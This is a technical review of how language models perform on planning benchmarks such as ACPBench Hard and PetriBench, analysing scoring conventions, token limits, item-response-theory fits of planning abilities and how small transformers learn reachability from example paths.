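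The small Granite model that Kokel and colleagues had fine-tuned for ACPBench did badly on the open questions. In preliminary experiments it tended to answer with "yes", "no" or a letter from A to D, as it had learned to do in training.

Some of the scores depend on conventions, such as how actions are numbered. On validation, o1-preview got only 26%, while the smaller o1-mini got 78%. But 86% of o1-preview's wrong answers were off by one, some too high and some too low, so it was within one place of the right answer on about 90% of the questions. The benchmark counts from zero. In a published example about a ferry, the fifth action is the first that fails, and the stored answer is 4. Nothing in the question's wording indicates this, although a model could infer it from the worked examples. Counting from one could explain the answers that were one too high, but not those that were one too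 low.

On the justification task, Llama 3.1 405B sometimes found a shorter valid plan that wasn't simply the given plan with actions removed, or kept the given actions and changed their order. These answers scored 0 because the task is to spot unnecessary actions, but they show that the model could find a way to reach the goal.

### Listing every possible action

An applicability answer scores 1 if it lists exactly the applicable actions and 0 otherwise, so a single error makes the whole answer wrong. If a model is right about each of 8 applicable actions 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 8 right in 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of cases. It can also fail by including actions that aren't applicable. If a model judged each of the 84 ferry actions with 97% accuracy, GPT-4o's rate on the yes/no questions, and its errors were again independent, it would judge them all correctly 8% of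 the time (0.97⁸⁴ ≈ 0.08). GPT-4o's 97% on single actions is therefore compatible with its 25% on complete lists.

The same arithmetic applies to the whole set of questions, where the average number of applicable actions ranges from fewer than 3 in some domains to 66 in ALFWorld. If a model listed each applicable action 90% of the time and never listed an inapplicable one, it would score about 45% overall, based on each domain's average list length. That is almost exactly what o1-preview scored. A rate of 80% would give roughly GPT-4o's score.

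However, the results by domain do not fit this account. The table gives o1-preview's scores, each based on ten questions. "Partial credit" is its applicability score under a more lenient measure. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen applicable action would correctly answer the next-action questions.

| Domain | Applicable actions (average) | Complete list, % | Partial credit, % | Next action, % | Random next action, % |
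|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldminer | 2.8 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 43 |
| Visitall | 2.8 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 49 |
| Grid | 4.0 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 36 |
| Blocksworld | 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 39 |
| Ferry | 5.0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 19 |
| Grippers | 6.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Rovers | 7.9 | 20 | 57 | 90 | 26 |
| Satellite | 8.0 | 20 | 29 | 80 | 4 |
| Logistics | 9.5 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 14 |
| Floortile | 9.5 | 20 | 73 | 80 | 22 |
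| Depot | 9.7 | 30 | 54 | 80 | 11 |
| Swap | 37.8 | 30 | 63 | 90 | 21 |
| ALFWorld | 66.2 | 0 | 20 | 90 | 3 |

In the four domains with the shortest lists, o1-preview got 95% of the lists right. In the five domains with about eight to ten applicable actions, it got 22% right. Length alone cannot explain this drop, because a score of 95% on lists of three or four actions implies a reliability of nearly 99% per action, which would still give 88% on lists of nine. o1-preview did better on Swap, where it got three out of ten lists right even though they average 38 actions, presumably because Swap has only one kind of action and its lists are very regular.

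Kokel and colleagues say the lenient measure lets an answer omit actions but not invent them. They compute it with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of actions in both the answer and the true list divided by the number in either. This measure raises o1-preview's score from 44% to 57%. Mixtral 8x22B, an ordinary language model, gains the most, going from 10% to 38%.

If o1-preview had only missed one action in ten, partial credit would have raised its score to about 90%. In ferry, Grippers, Logistics, Goldminer and Visitall, its partial score is the same as its strict score, so all 25 of its wrong answers there (out of 73 overall) received no credit. These answers may have been nearly right if a single invented action cancelled all credit, but if the measure was plain Jaccard similarity, they contained no correct actions. That would be strange in the ferry domain, where o1-preview answered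 all ten next-action questions correctly and so could name an action that applies. An empty answer, or one in the wrong notation, would be a more likely explanation than ignorance of the rules.

An invented action is worse for a planner than a missing one because it can lead the planner to produce a plan that nobody can carry out. A missing action may prevent the planner from finding a plan that exists, but any plan it does find will work.

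### Answers cut short

Kokel and colleagues limited responses to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the two GPT OSS models, which are open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI released in 2025. Their settings also ended each response at the first blank line, so a model that wrote an introductory sentence and a blank line before its list would have lost the whole list.

Such a loss would not show up as a parsing error, because the program that reads the answers discards whatever does not fit the expected notation, and its grammar accepts an empty list. Kokel and colleagues report that parsing errors were negligible for nearly all models. They also acknowledge that the program can pick up the wrong part of a response that contains several answers. This matters most for reasoning models, whose responses may include several rejected answers before the final one.

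For ALFWorld, the limit may have made a complete answer impossible. A list of 66 actions leaves about 15 tokens per action, and the longest list, with 99 actions, leaves about 10. An action with several object names can easily take more. In Visitall and Goldminer, no list has more than four actions, so a model that begins its answer straight away has plenty of tokens.

DeepSeek R1's results look suspicious. It scored 5% on applicability, while DeepSeek V3, an ordinary language model built on the same base model, scored 21%. R1 also scored lower than V3 on next action (36% to 47%) and fact reachability (24% to 32%). Training a model to reason should not make it worse at all three tasks. But R1 matched V3 on progression (77% to 76%), so the evaluation settings did not spoil every answer. Applicability requires the longest lists, so it would suffer most if responses were cut off.

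GPT OSS 120B provides stronger evidence. It scored 78% on next action and 0% on applicability. An action that shortens the distance to the goal must be applicable, so a model that names one in more than three quarters of cases should occasionally list all the applicable actions in a state that has only two or three. Its score of zero out of 130 probably reflects a problem with the form of the answers, whether truncation, notation or the way the program read them. Kokel and colleagues take the result as a sign that the model struggles to generate answers, since it did decently on yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

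The 1,000-token limit cannot have included o1-preview's hidden reasoning. The model averaged 5,705 tokens on ACPBench's multiple-choice questions, so a total of 1,000 would have left it without an answer most of the time, and it could not have scored 89% on progression.

Huang and colleagues later put the same questions to open-weight models, most of them from 2026, with higher limits of 8,192 to 32,768 tokens and a separate step to extract the final answer from the reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B scored 39% on applicability, far above R1's 5% but below o1-preview. Models that could keep notes in files still produced many incomplete lists. The low limit may therefore have distorted some models' scores, but the task remains hard without it.

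### Choosing one good action

The o1-preview model scored 80% on the next-action task, almost twice its score on the applicability task. This seems backwards, because finding an optimal next action is PSPACE-hard in general, while listing the applicable actions only requires checking each action's preconditions against the current state.

The ferry example shows how this can happen. Car c2 is on board at l0 and has to get to l1. Sailing there is the only good move, and a model can find it by noticing where the car on board is meant to go. To list every possible action, it also has to know that the other cars cannot board and that debarking c2 is legal, though pointless. When choosing a good move, the model can use the goal to narrow its options, and it needs only one right answer even when there are several.

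A program that picked at random among the applicable actions would score 24%, averaged over the domains. The smaller models scored between 17% and 25%, which is about the same or worse. But the comparison favors the random program, because it is given the list of applicable actions, which the smaller models almost never managed to produce.

The large models' scores are well above chance overall. In the Satellite domain, o1-preview was right 80% of the time, although only 4% of the applicable actions are good. In ALFWorld, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 3% by chance.

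In some other domains, several models did worse than chance, most clearly in Floortile. Its robots paint floor tiles and cannot step on wet paint, so a robot that paints in the wrong order can block its own way. Random choice would have scored 22%, but GPT-4o scored 10%, and DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0%, while o1-preview scored 80%. A model that always takes the step that looks most like progress towards the goal would score below chance here, although the notation could also be the cause of the low scores.

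The next-action scores in Grippers are harder to explain. In this domain, one of the easiest, robots carry balls from room to room. All nine large models in the comparison by domain scored between 10% and 30%, around the 20% that random choice would give, and o1-preview scored 10%. Grippers was also the domain in which o1-preview got no credit for its lists of applicable actions. Because the best model failed on two different tasks in such an easy domain, it seems more likely that its answers did not match the form the validator expects than that it could not solve the problems. Without Grippers, o1-preview's next-action score would be 86%.

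Kokel and colleagues suggest that a good enough model could serve directly as a policy, choosing every action. A model that picks an optimal action 80% of the time would take ten optimal steps in a row only 11% of the time, if its errors were independent. A wrong move in the ferry world leads to a detour, but in Floortile it can make the goal permanently unreachable.

### Naming something that can never happen

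The fact-reachability question reads, "What proposition can never hold in any potentially reachable state?" One ferry example has two locations and five cars, which gives 18 facts of the kinds the prompt lists: two for the ferry's position, ten for the cars' positions, five for a car being on board, and one for the ferry being empty. All 18 are reachable, so the answer is "None".

Some ACPBench questions were easy because they included malformed facts, such as one car being located at another. Such facts cannot count as answers in ACPBench Hard, because otherwise "None" would be wrong in the ferry example. Removing the options therefore also removed some of the impossible facts that were easiest to recognize.

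Under the domain's rules, the ferry can take any car anywhere, so every fact of these kinds is reachable from any ferry state. "None" should therefore be the right answer to all ten ferry questions. A model that always answered "None" would score at least 8% on fact reachability, and more if the same holds in other domains.

Among ordinary language models, larger models did no better on this task. Llama 3.1 8B scored 33%, GPT-4o 32%, and Llama 3.1 405B 26%. With only 130 questions, these scores are hardly distinguishable. The two o1 models scored 60% and 66%. If reachability has to be worked out in steps, we would expect a gain from reasoning but not from size, though the o1 models may also have scored higher because they were better at recognizing when to answer "None".

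Kokel and colleagues say action reachability is harder because it requires considering several preconditions together. That is true of actions in general, but the model can pick the easiest impossible action it can find. In their ferry example, the stored answer is "sail from l0 to l0", which requires no search. The PSPACE result is about deciding whether a given action is reachable, and it has little bearing on how hard it is to find one clearly impossible action.

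The models' correct answers were mostly of this easy kind. Five of DeepSeek V3's six, and four of Llama 3.1 405B's five, were that a block cannot be stacked on or unstacked from itself. These models could recognise a degenerate action in Blocksworld, the most familiar domain, but rarely did so elsewhere. The English prompts may be partly responsible. In the ferry domain, someone who does not know that sailing to the same place is forbidden could reasonably think that every action is possible.

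Only OpenAI's models correctly answered "None" to any of the action questions. All eight of o1-mini's right answers were "None", as were nine of o1-preview's 16. "None" is therefore correct for at least nine of the 130 questions, so a model that always answered "None" would score at least 7%, more than o1-mini (6%) or the best ordinary language model, DeepSeek V3 (5%).

Only o1-preview did clearly better than this floor, though not by much. Apart from "None", it gave seven correct answers, four of which involved a block and itself. At most 121 questions have an action as the correct answer, so it answered about 6% of these correctly, or somewhat more if "None" is correct for more questions than the known cases.

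Huang and colleagues traced one model's failure on a Logistics problem with three airports and several other locations. Any action that unloads the aeroplane somewhere other than an airport would have been a right answer. The model correctly noted that a flight needs an airport at both ends, but it inferred which places were airports from where the aeroplane was standing and ignored the declarations in the problem. It therefore concluded that a flight between two real airports was impossible, although that flight was possible in the initial state. Its notes included a reminder to check whether any other location could be an airport, but it never did so.

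A higher token limit does not seem to help with action reachability. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 57% on fact reachability, not far behind o1-preview, but only 6.9% on action reachability (nine of 130 questions). It would have scored at least as well by always answering "None".

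## One planning ability or two: what improves with model size and what does not

A model's scores on ACPBench Hard vary widely from task to task. This may be because some tasks require more of a single planning ability than others, or because the tasks require separate abilities, so that a model can improve at one without improving at another. The distinction matters for world models because a model could correctly predict what every single action does and still be unable to work out which states sequences of actions lead to.

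In the benchmark's original results, Llama 3.1 405B was far better than Llama 3.1 8B at progression but no better at fact reachability, which hints that the two tasks require separate abilities. Huang and colleagues examined this systematically by giving the 1,040 questions to eleven open-weight models: six Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, three Gemma models and two Granite models. The models answered directly, with a chain of thought, or with a scratchpad, which was a set of files where the model listed the states it had visited, the dead ends it had met and its candidate answers. Huang and colleagues left out the scratchpad results of three models.

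### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate pupils' abilities from their right and wrong answers when some questions are harder than others. Each respondent i has an ability θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty bⱼ on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

p = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

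If a respondent's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88% if it is two units higher and 95% if it is three. A program estimates the abilities and difficulties by searching for the values that best fit the observed answers. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, a respondent is one model in one condition, and a question's difficulty is a base level for its task plus a correction for that question.

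If planning is a single ability, a model that is better at one task must be better at all of them. We can check this roughly on the two Llama models by treating all questions within a task as equally hard. The smaller model scored 40% on progression and the larger one 74%, a difference of 1.45 units of ability. The same difference should have raised the score on fact reachability from 33% to 68%, but the larger model scored 26%.

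Two abilities can combine in different ways. In one version, a right answer requires success on both counts, so the two chances multiply:

p = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂)

Suppose a question has difficulty 0 on both scales, and a model has a first ability of 3 and a second ability of −1. Its chance of a right answer is 0.95 × 0.27, or about 26%. Raising the first ability to 6 increases this only to 27%, and raising it further cannot increase the chance beyond that. If the first ability stays at 3, raising the second from −1 to 1 increases the chance to 70%.

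In the other version, the abilities add up, so that strength in one makes up for weakness in the other:

p = σ(θᵢ₁ + θᵢ₂ − dⱼ)

Here dⱼ is the question's overall difficulty. With dⱼ = 0, the same model would have an 88% chance, because 3 − 1 = 2.

### How strong is the case for two?

Huang and colleagues fitted both versions with up to four abilities. More abilities always allow a closer fit, so they used two standard scores that penalise extra parameters, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Lower is better on both. If k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, then

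AIC = 2k − 2 ln L and BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

The product formula with two abilities had the lowest AIC and BIC. Its AIC was 20,978, compared with 21,245 for a single ability, and its BIC was 21,408, compared with 21,460.

The BIC result depends on what counts as an observation. BIC and AIC differ by k(ln n − 2), where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations, so n can be calculated from the published values. It was 9, the number of language models in the original fit. But each model answered in three conditions, so the fit had 27 respondents. With n = 27, the BIC would be about 22,656 for one ability and 23,801 for two, which favours one ability. The same is true for any n of 10 or more. AIC doesn't involve n and still favours two.

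Better evidence comes from answers that Huang and colleagues held back from the fit. A second ability helped to predict these, but only slightly. The one-ability model predicted 84.7% of them correctly, and the two-ability product model 86.1%. The two-ability model's probabilities were also more accurate, with an average log loss of 0.325 instead of 0.357. Adding a third and then a fourth ability lowered the loss only to 0.321 and 0.319.

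Adding a second ability barely improved the additive formula, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the two abilities cannot compensate for each other. But this result was almost guaranteed, because the formula uses θᵢ₁ and θᵢ₂ only through their sum. That sum is a single number for each respondent, so the formula is the one-ability formula with extra parameters. A fair comparison would let each task weight the two abilities differently. Huang and colleagues also did not try a single ability whose effect is steeper on some questions than on others. The results favour the product formula over the simplest one-ability formula, but they do not show whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other.

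### Local steps and the whole state space

The fit gives every task a difficulty on each of the two scales. Zero is the average over the eight tasks.

| Task | Difficulty on the first scale | Difficulty on the second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| Validation | +1.5 | −1.6 |
| Next action | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Progression | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Landmarks | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| Justification | −0.8 | −3.2 |
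| Action reachability | −1.1 | +3.6 |
| Fact reachability | −1.6 | +0.5 |

Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability as operational reasoning, which means judging whether an action applies and what it changes. They interpret the second as structural enumeration, which means surveying the state space to find out what is reachable and what every plan must pass through. Most of the table fits this interpretation. Validation and progression are harder on the first scale, while landmarks and both kinds of reachability are harder on the second.

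Applicability fits less well. It is the hardest task on the first scale, as expected, but it is also harder than fact reachability and landmarks on the second. Listing the applicable actions requires looking only at the current state, but the model has to produce every candidate. The open questions about reachability also require the model to produce a fact or an action itself. The second ability may therefore have as much to do with producing candidates as with exploring states.

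### A flat ability and rising scores

To see what improves with size, Huang and colleagues ran a regression of the fitted abilities on the logarithm of the number of parameters and on the condition. The coefficients show how much each ability changes:

| | First ability | Second ability |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of log size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Chain of thought instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
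| Scratchpad instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

A four-unit increase in ability can raise the chance of a right answer from 12% to 88%, so size has a very large effect on the first ability and almost none on the second. Huang and colleagues give no margins of error for these coefficients, which they estimated from about 30 respondents. The respondents are also not independent, because they are eleven models from three developers, with each model counted two or three times.

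Scores on the tasks that depend on the second ability vary between respondents, even though that ability does not improve with model size. The average score across respondents was 29% on fact reachability and 25% on landmarks. Qwen3.5-27B with a chain of thought scored 57% and 54%, and Gemma 4 12B, with less than half as many parameters, scored 47% and 58%.

The product formula can explain such gains without any change in the second ability. Suppose the second factor on a reachability question is 0.6 for every model. A small model whose first ability is one unit below the question's difficulty has a first factor of 0.27, so it answers correctly 16% of the time. A large model whose first ability is three units above the difficulty has a first factor of 0.95, so it answers correctly 57% of the time. The score more than triples, and in the fit the whole gain would come from the first ability.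 This may be the correct explanation, because a model that misreads single actions will also misjudge sequences of them. But a "flat" second ability then means that no gain with model size remains after the first ability has accounted for as much as it can.

The questions also provide little evidence about the second ability. Action reachability is by far the hardest task on the second scale, with an average score of 2.9%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a task that nearly every model fails does little to distinguish better models from worse ones. The evidence on whether the second ability improves with model size therefore comes mainly from the fact reachability and landmark tasks.

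They also sorted the questions into four groups by difficulty on the second scale. With the scratchpad, Qwen3.5-27B scored 96.5% on the easiest group and 1.0% on the hardest. This gap is weak evidence of a barrier that notes cannot remove, because the sorting is partly circular. The fit assigns a high difficulty to questions that the models got wrong, and Qwen3.5-27B was one of those models. The hardest group would therefore have low scores even if its questions had nothing else in common.

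The scratchpad improved on the chain of thought for only one of the eight models that could use it, even though keeping explicit lists of visited states should help with a search. On a sample of 800 questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 48% with direct answers, 62% with a chain of thought and 54% with the scratchpad.

### What yes/no questions hide

Huang and colleagues also compared the open questions with yes/no versions. With a chain of thought, the models answered 63% of the yes/no questions about action reachability correctly, but only 3% of the open ones.

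The table gives averages over all conditions. The last column shows the yes/no scores corrected for guessing in the same way as for ACPBench above.

| Task | Open, % | Yes/no, % | Yes/no without guessing, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 45.5 | 71.3 | 42.6 |
| Progression | 46.0 | 85.3 | 70.6 |
| Fact reachability | 29.1 | 75.2 | 50.4 |
| Landmarks | 24.5 | 76.8 | 53.6 |
| Applicability | 15.5 | 81.7 | 63.4 |
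| Action reachability | 2.9 | 62.5 | 25.0 |

The gap between the first two columns grows almost perfectly with a task's difficulty on the second scale. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign that supplying candidates helps most where the second ability is needed. However, the yes/no scores vary much less than the open ones, so the gap is large wherever the open score is low. Because Huang and colleagues fitted the difficulties to those same open scores, some pattern like this was bound to appear.

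When guessing is removed, the pattern mostly disappears. The gap is 22 points for action reachability, 21 for fact reachability and 25 for progression, which belongs to the first ability. Applicability, the only task that requires a complete list, has a much larger gap of 48 points. The format matters a great deal, but these numbers don't show that it matters more for surveying the state space than for judging local steps.

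### Judgements from activations and judgements in words

A model's open answer can be wrong even when the network has computed the relevant information. To look for such cases, Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of the Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a candidate answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time, while the models' own judgements of the same candidates were right 50% of the time.

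The probe was right and the model wrong in 32% of cases, and both were wrong in 18%. It follows that both were right in 34% and only the model was right in 16%. The probes were most accurate on progression, at 88%. Their accuracy was 71% on fact reachability but only about 58% on landmarks and action reachability. Huang and colleagues infer that the models often have usable information about local steps that their answers don't reflect, but have weaker information on the other tasks.

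The models' 50% is a strangely low baseline. On progression, the probe was right and the model wrong in 45% of cases, so the model cannot have been right in more than 55%. Yet the models averaged 85% on the yes/no questions about progression. The two experiments used different candidates, and the 85% covers more models, but part of the gap between activations and outputs probably comes from how the models were asked for a judgement. This does not affect the differences between tasks, which concern only the probes.

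### Handing over the reachable facts

If the models cannot survey the state space, doing it for them should help. Huang and colleagues used a planner to find all the reachable facts in each problem and added the list to the prompt. They listed facts rather than whole states because one Logistics problem had more than 200,000 states within eight steps. For questions about action reachability, they listed the reachable actions instead.

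Huang and colleagues report results for Qwen3.5-27B with two other aids. With one, the model wrote a program to explore the state space. With the other, which they call memory, it repeatedly analysed its failures and tried again.

| Task | Chain of thought, % | Complete list, % | Own program, % | Memory, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact reachability | 56.9 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 63.1 |
| Landmarks | 53.8 | 52.3 | 22.3 | 65.4 |
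| Action reachability | 6.9 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Applicability | 39.2 | 43.8 | 27.7 | 46.9 |
| Progression | 76.2 | 74.6 | 13.1 | 82.3 |
| Validation | 93.1 | 94.6 | 55.4 | 96.2 |

The complete list raised the fact reachability score by 13 points. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the gain came from the list's content. A list altered to support a wrong answer cut the score by about 23 points. A partial list, containing only facts that short plans can reach, lowered the score to 37%, probably because the model treated the missing facts as unreachable. Results for Gemma 4 12B were much the same, and its score rose from 47% to 66% with the complete list.

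Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read such a survey but cannot produce one. That inability explains only some of the failures. With the complete list, a fact-reachability question requires no search, because the model only has to name a fact that is not on the list, or answer "None" if every fact is there. It still got 30% of these questions wrong. The list removed less than a third of the errors the model made with a chain of thought.

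On action reachability, the same help raised the score by three points. A correct answer is any action missing from the list of reachable ones, and the model failed to give one nine times out of ten. Some lists may have been incomplete, since Huang and colleagues shortened the longest ones to summaries. But the missing actions are often degenerate, such as sailing from a port to itself, and a model that never generates such an action will not check whether it is on the list. The difficulty is then in generating the candidate, and a survey of the state space does not remove it.

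The list did not help with landmarks either. This is less surprising, because a fact can be reachable without every plan having to make it true.

Huang and colleagues also refitted the two abilities with these results included. They found that the complete list raised the second ability by 0.22 to 0.80 units (a 95% interval) and had no clear effect on the first. They conclude that only changing who does the enumeration affects the second ability. But the memory condition, which supplied no enumeration, raised the second ability about as much, by 0.45 to 0.71 units, and raised the first as well. The extra attempts may account for some of this gain.

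### Programs that enumerate states

When the model had to write its own program, its score on fact reachability fell to 35%. Huang and colleagues ran each program in an isolated container and passed the output back to the model. In 325 of the 1,040 cases, the program explored the state space correctly, and the model answered all of these correctly. Most failures came from programs that described the problem wrongly and so explored the wrong space.

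The model's difficulty was evidently in turning the English description into exact code. It does not look like a specific weakness in surveying states, because the steepest fall in the table, from 76% to 13%, is on progression, which requires only the effects of one action. The model could usually state these effects in words, but its programs got them wrong in 107 of 130 cases. Gemma 4 12B used up its whole budget of 32,768 tokens in half of its attempts, and for 35% of the questions it never produced a program that ran.

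Earlier work suggests that feedback makes the difference. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write two short Python functions for each problem type. The successor function returns every state that a single action can lead to, and the other function tests whether a state meets the goal. A person read the code and told GPT-4 about errors. An ordinary search program then used the functions to search for solutions without further calls to the model.

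One of the problems was the 24 Game, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. A state is the list of numbers still in play, and an action replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient. Over five attempts, GPT-4 needed an average of 1.2 exchanges to write a correct successor function. Breadth-first search with these functions solved all 1,361 solvable games in the collection and correctly reported that the remaining game has no solution. Each game has at most 4,573 states, and searching the whole collection took 2 to 7 seconds, about as long as a single call to GPT-4.

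Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search*, replaced the person with automatic tests. Some tests check whether the function finds all the known successors of a state. Others look for impossible results, such as a successor in the 24 Game that isn't exactly one number shorter than the state before it. When a test fails, the model gets the result and revises its code, with up to ten calls per function. Cao and colleagues tried this on five kinds of problem, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. On each kind, most models produced code that solved all the test problems in at least one of five attempts. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, but three others, mostly smaller ones, were excluded because they performed poorly.

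The models in these studies had easier conditions than Qwen3.5-27B. They wrote code once for a whole domain and got feedback on their mistakes, while the Qwen model wrote a new program for each question. The English prompts of ACPBench Hard also leave out some formal preconditions, and a test could have exposed a wrong guess about them. Thought of Search still agrees with part of Huang and colleagues' account. Katz and colleagues had the language model supply the successor function, which contains only local knowledge about which actions apply and what they change, and used a conventional program to explore the state space.

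### Larger models and longer reasoning

No model in the study had more than 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues say that different abilities may emerge in larger ones. The original results for ACPBench Hard already include larger models. In Kokel and colleagues' tables, scores on fact reachability range from 18% for DeepSeek Coder 33B to 68% for GPT OSS 120B, and scores on landmarks range from 4% to 56%. Only the action reachability scores stay low, between 0% and 13%.

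The spread comes mainly from reasoning models. No ordinary language model of any size scored above 37% on fact reachability, while four of the five large reasoning models scored at least 50%. The exception was DeepSeek R1, whose answers may have hit the token limit. Size also seems to have helped within the GPT OSS family, where the 20-billion-parameter version scored 50% and the larger one 68%.

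*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that tests the strongest models on similar questions. It uses Petri nets, a formalism for describing systems such as factories and communication protocols. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which can fire when their input places hold enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the output places. The distribution of tokens is the state, transitions correspond to actions, and the required tokens correspond to preconditions.

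One of the benchmark's tasks is to count the states reachable in at most three firings. Another is to decide whether a given transition can ever fire, which is action reachability as a yes/no question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each of the three difficulty levels.

| Model and reasoning effort | Counting states: easy / medium / hard | Can it ever fire: easy / medium / hard |
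|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 98.2 / 95.8 / 86.2 | 99.5 / 97.0 / 91.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 75.0 / 37.8 / 12.8 | 82.5 / 59.0 / 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 95.5 / 91.8 / 72.2 | 97.5 / 93.5 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, high | 13.8 / 1.5 / 0.2 | 51.5 / 51.5 / 48.5 |

Gemma 4 31B, which is close in size to the largest models that Huang and colleagues tested, did no better than guessing on the second task. Researchers who tested only models of that size could easily conclude that the ability does not grow with size. The two strongest models answered about nine in ten of the hardest questions correctly, on nets with an average of 622 transitions. The developers' models differ in much more than size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. But the two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol differ only in reasoning length, and longer reasoning raised the model's score on the hardest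 firing questions from 55% to 91%. In Huang and colleagues' regression, a chain of thought slightly lowered the second ability.

These questions are easier than the open ones in ACPBench Hard because the prompt states all the rules exactly and the model does not have to think of a candidate. Every impossible transition also needs tokens in two places that can never hold them at the same time, much as "stack A on A" needs block A to be both in the hand and clear. A model could look for that pattern instead of checking which states can be reached. It would still have to find the pattern in a large net, and a simple statistical model given only features such as the numbers of places and tokens beat guessing by just 4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol improved even more at counting states, where no such pattern helps.

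Koussios and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 2,960 wrong answers by the first mistake in the reasoning. With more reasoning effort, models made fewer mistakes in searching, generalizing and counting, but misread or wrongly executed about as many transitions. This is nearly the reverse of the earlier finding that longer reasoning improves local steps and leaves the survey unchanged. The classification is approximate because people did not check every case and the sample included at most three failures for each combination of model, task, difficulty and answer type.

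PetriBench does support the more general claim that planning involves more than one ability. A single common factor accounts for 92% of the variation in scores between models and tasks on the easy questions, but only 79% on the hard ones. In a third task, models must find the smallest number of firings that brings a given number of tokens to a place. At the hard level, Grok 4.6 at extra-high effort scored 74% on this task and 27% on counting states, while Claude Opus 5 at high effort scored 47% and 82%. No single ability could produce this reversal. Both tasks require looking several steps ahead, so the difference here is between finding a short route to a target and keeping track of every state along all the routes.

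## How a transformer learns reachability from example paths

Researchers cannot tell from a finished language model's benchmark scores how it learned which states are reachable. To study this, they train small transformers from scratch on artificial graphs, so they know every training example and can inspect the weights. Each node stands for a state and each directed edge for an action that leads from one state to another, so finding a plan means finding a path.

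*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of how a transformer learns reachability. It shows which part the model learns by predicting the next token and which part it misses.

### Two tables in the weights

Each training example in ALPINE is a short sequence of tokens that gives the source, the target, and then a path from one to the other. For a path from A to C through B, the sequence is "A C A B C". The model learns to predict each token from those before it, as language models do. In the test, it receives a new source and target and must write a valid path.

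To choose the next node, a transformer must determine whether an edge leads from the current node to each candidate and whether the target can be reached from that candidate. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can store this information for the whole graph if the list of numbers representing each token has about as many entries as the graph has nodes. Such a transformer finds a path between any two connected nodes with a probability arbitrarily close to 1. A trained model's failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the architecture is too weak.

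To find out what training does, they simplified the network until only two tables of weights remained. Table M has a row for each current node, and table V has a row for each target. If the current node is i and the target is j, the probability that the model chooses k next is

P(k | i, j) = exp(M_ik + V_jk) / Σ_l exp(M_il + V_jl)

A node is therefore a likely choice if it has a high weight both in M, as a neighbour of i, and in V, as a step towards j.

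Their theorem describes how training changes these weights. Let N_ijk be the number of times in the training data that k follows i on the way to j, and N_ij the number of times that anything does. The derivative of the training loss ℓ with respect to a weight in V is

∂ℓ/∂V_jk = Σ_i N_ij P(k | i, j) − Σ_i N_ijk

The first sum is how often the model predicts k as the next node on paths to j, and the second is how often k actually comes next. Training moves each weight in the opposite direction to its derivative. If k never comes next on a path to j, the second sum is zero and the derivative is always positive, so training always lowers the weight. If k comes next at least once, the derivative turns negative when the weight gets very low, which stops the weight from falling further. The same holds for M, with the current node and target swapped.

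M thus records the edges in the training paths. V records which nodes have appeared on a training path to each target, which Wang and colleagues call observed reachability. V does not distinguish a node that could reach the target but never appeared on a path to it from a node that cannot reach it.

### Four nodes

Suppose a graph has the edges A → B, B → C and C → D, and the training data contain two paths, A to B to C and C to D. All three edges occur, so M can learn them all. For target C, V learns B and C as good next nodes. For target D, it learns only D, because C is the source of the path to D and a source does not count as a next node.

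Now the model has to go from A to D. The table counts each learned weight as 1 and every other weight as 0.

| Candidate | Edge from A | Observed on the way to D | Total | Total with true reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From A, the right choice is B, but it ties with D, which has no edge from A. If the model chooses B, it then faces a similar tie between C and D, so with strong weights it would finish the path about one time in four. The training data contains everything needed to work out the route, but the training objective doesn't reward the model for combining that information. Once M has made B an unlikely step from C, minimizing the loss barely lowers the weight for B any further, and it never raises it.

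The model can still find paths between some pairs of nodes that it never saw paired in training. If the graph also had an edge E → B and the training data contained the path E to B to C to D, V would record that B lies on the way to D, and the model could then go from A to D. In the original graph, only A has an edge to B, so the only path that could teach this is the one in the test.

### Accuracy on larger graphs

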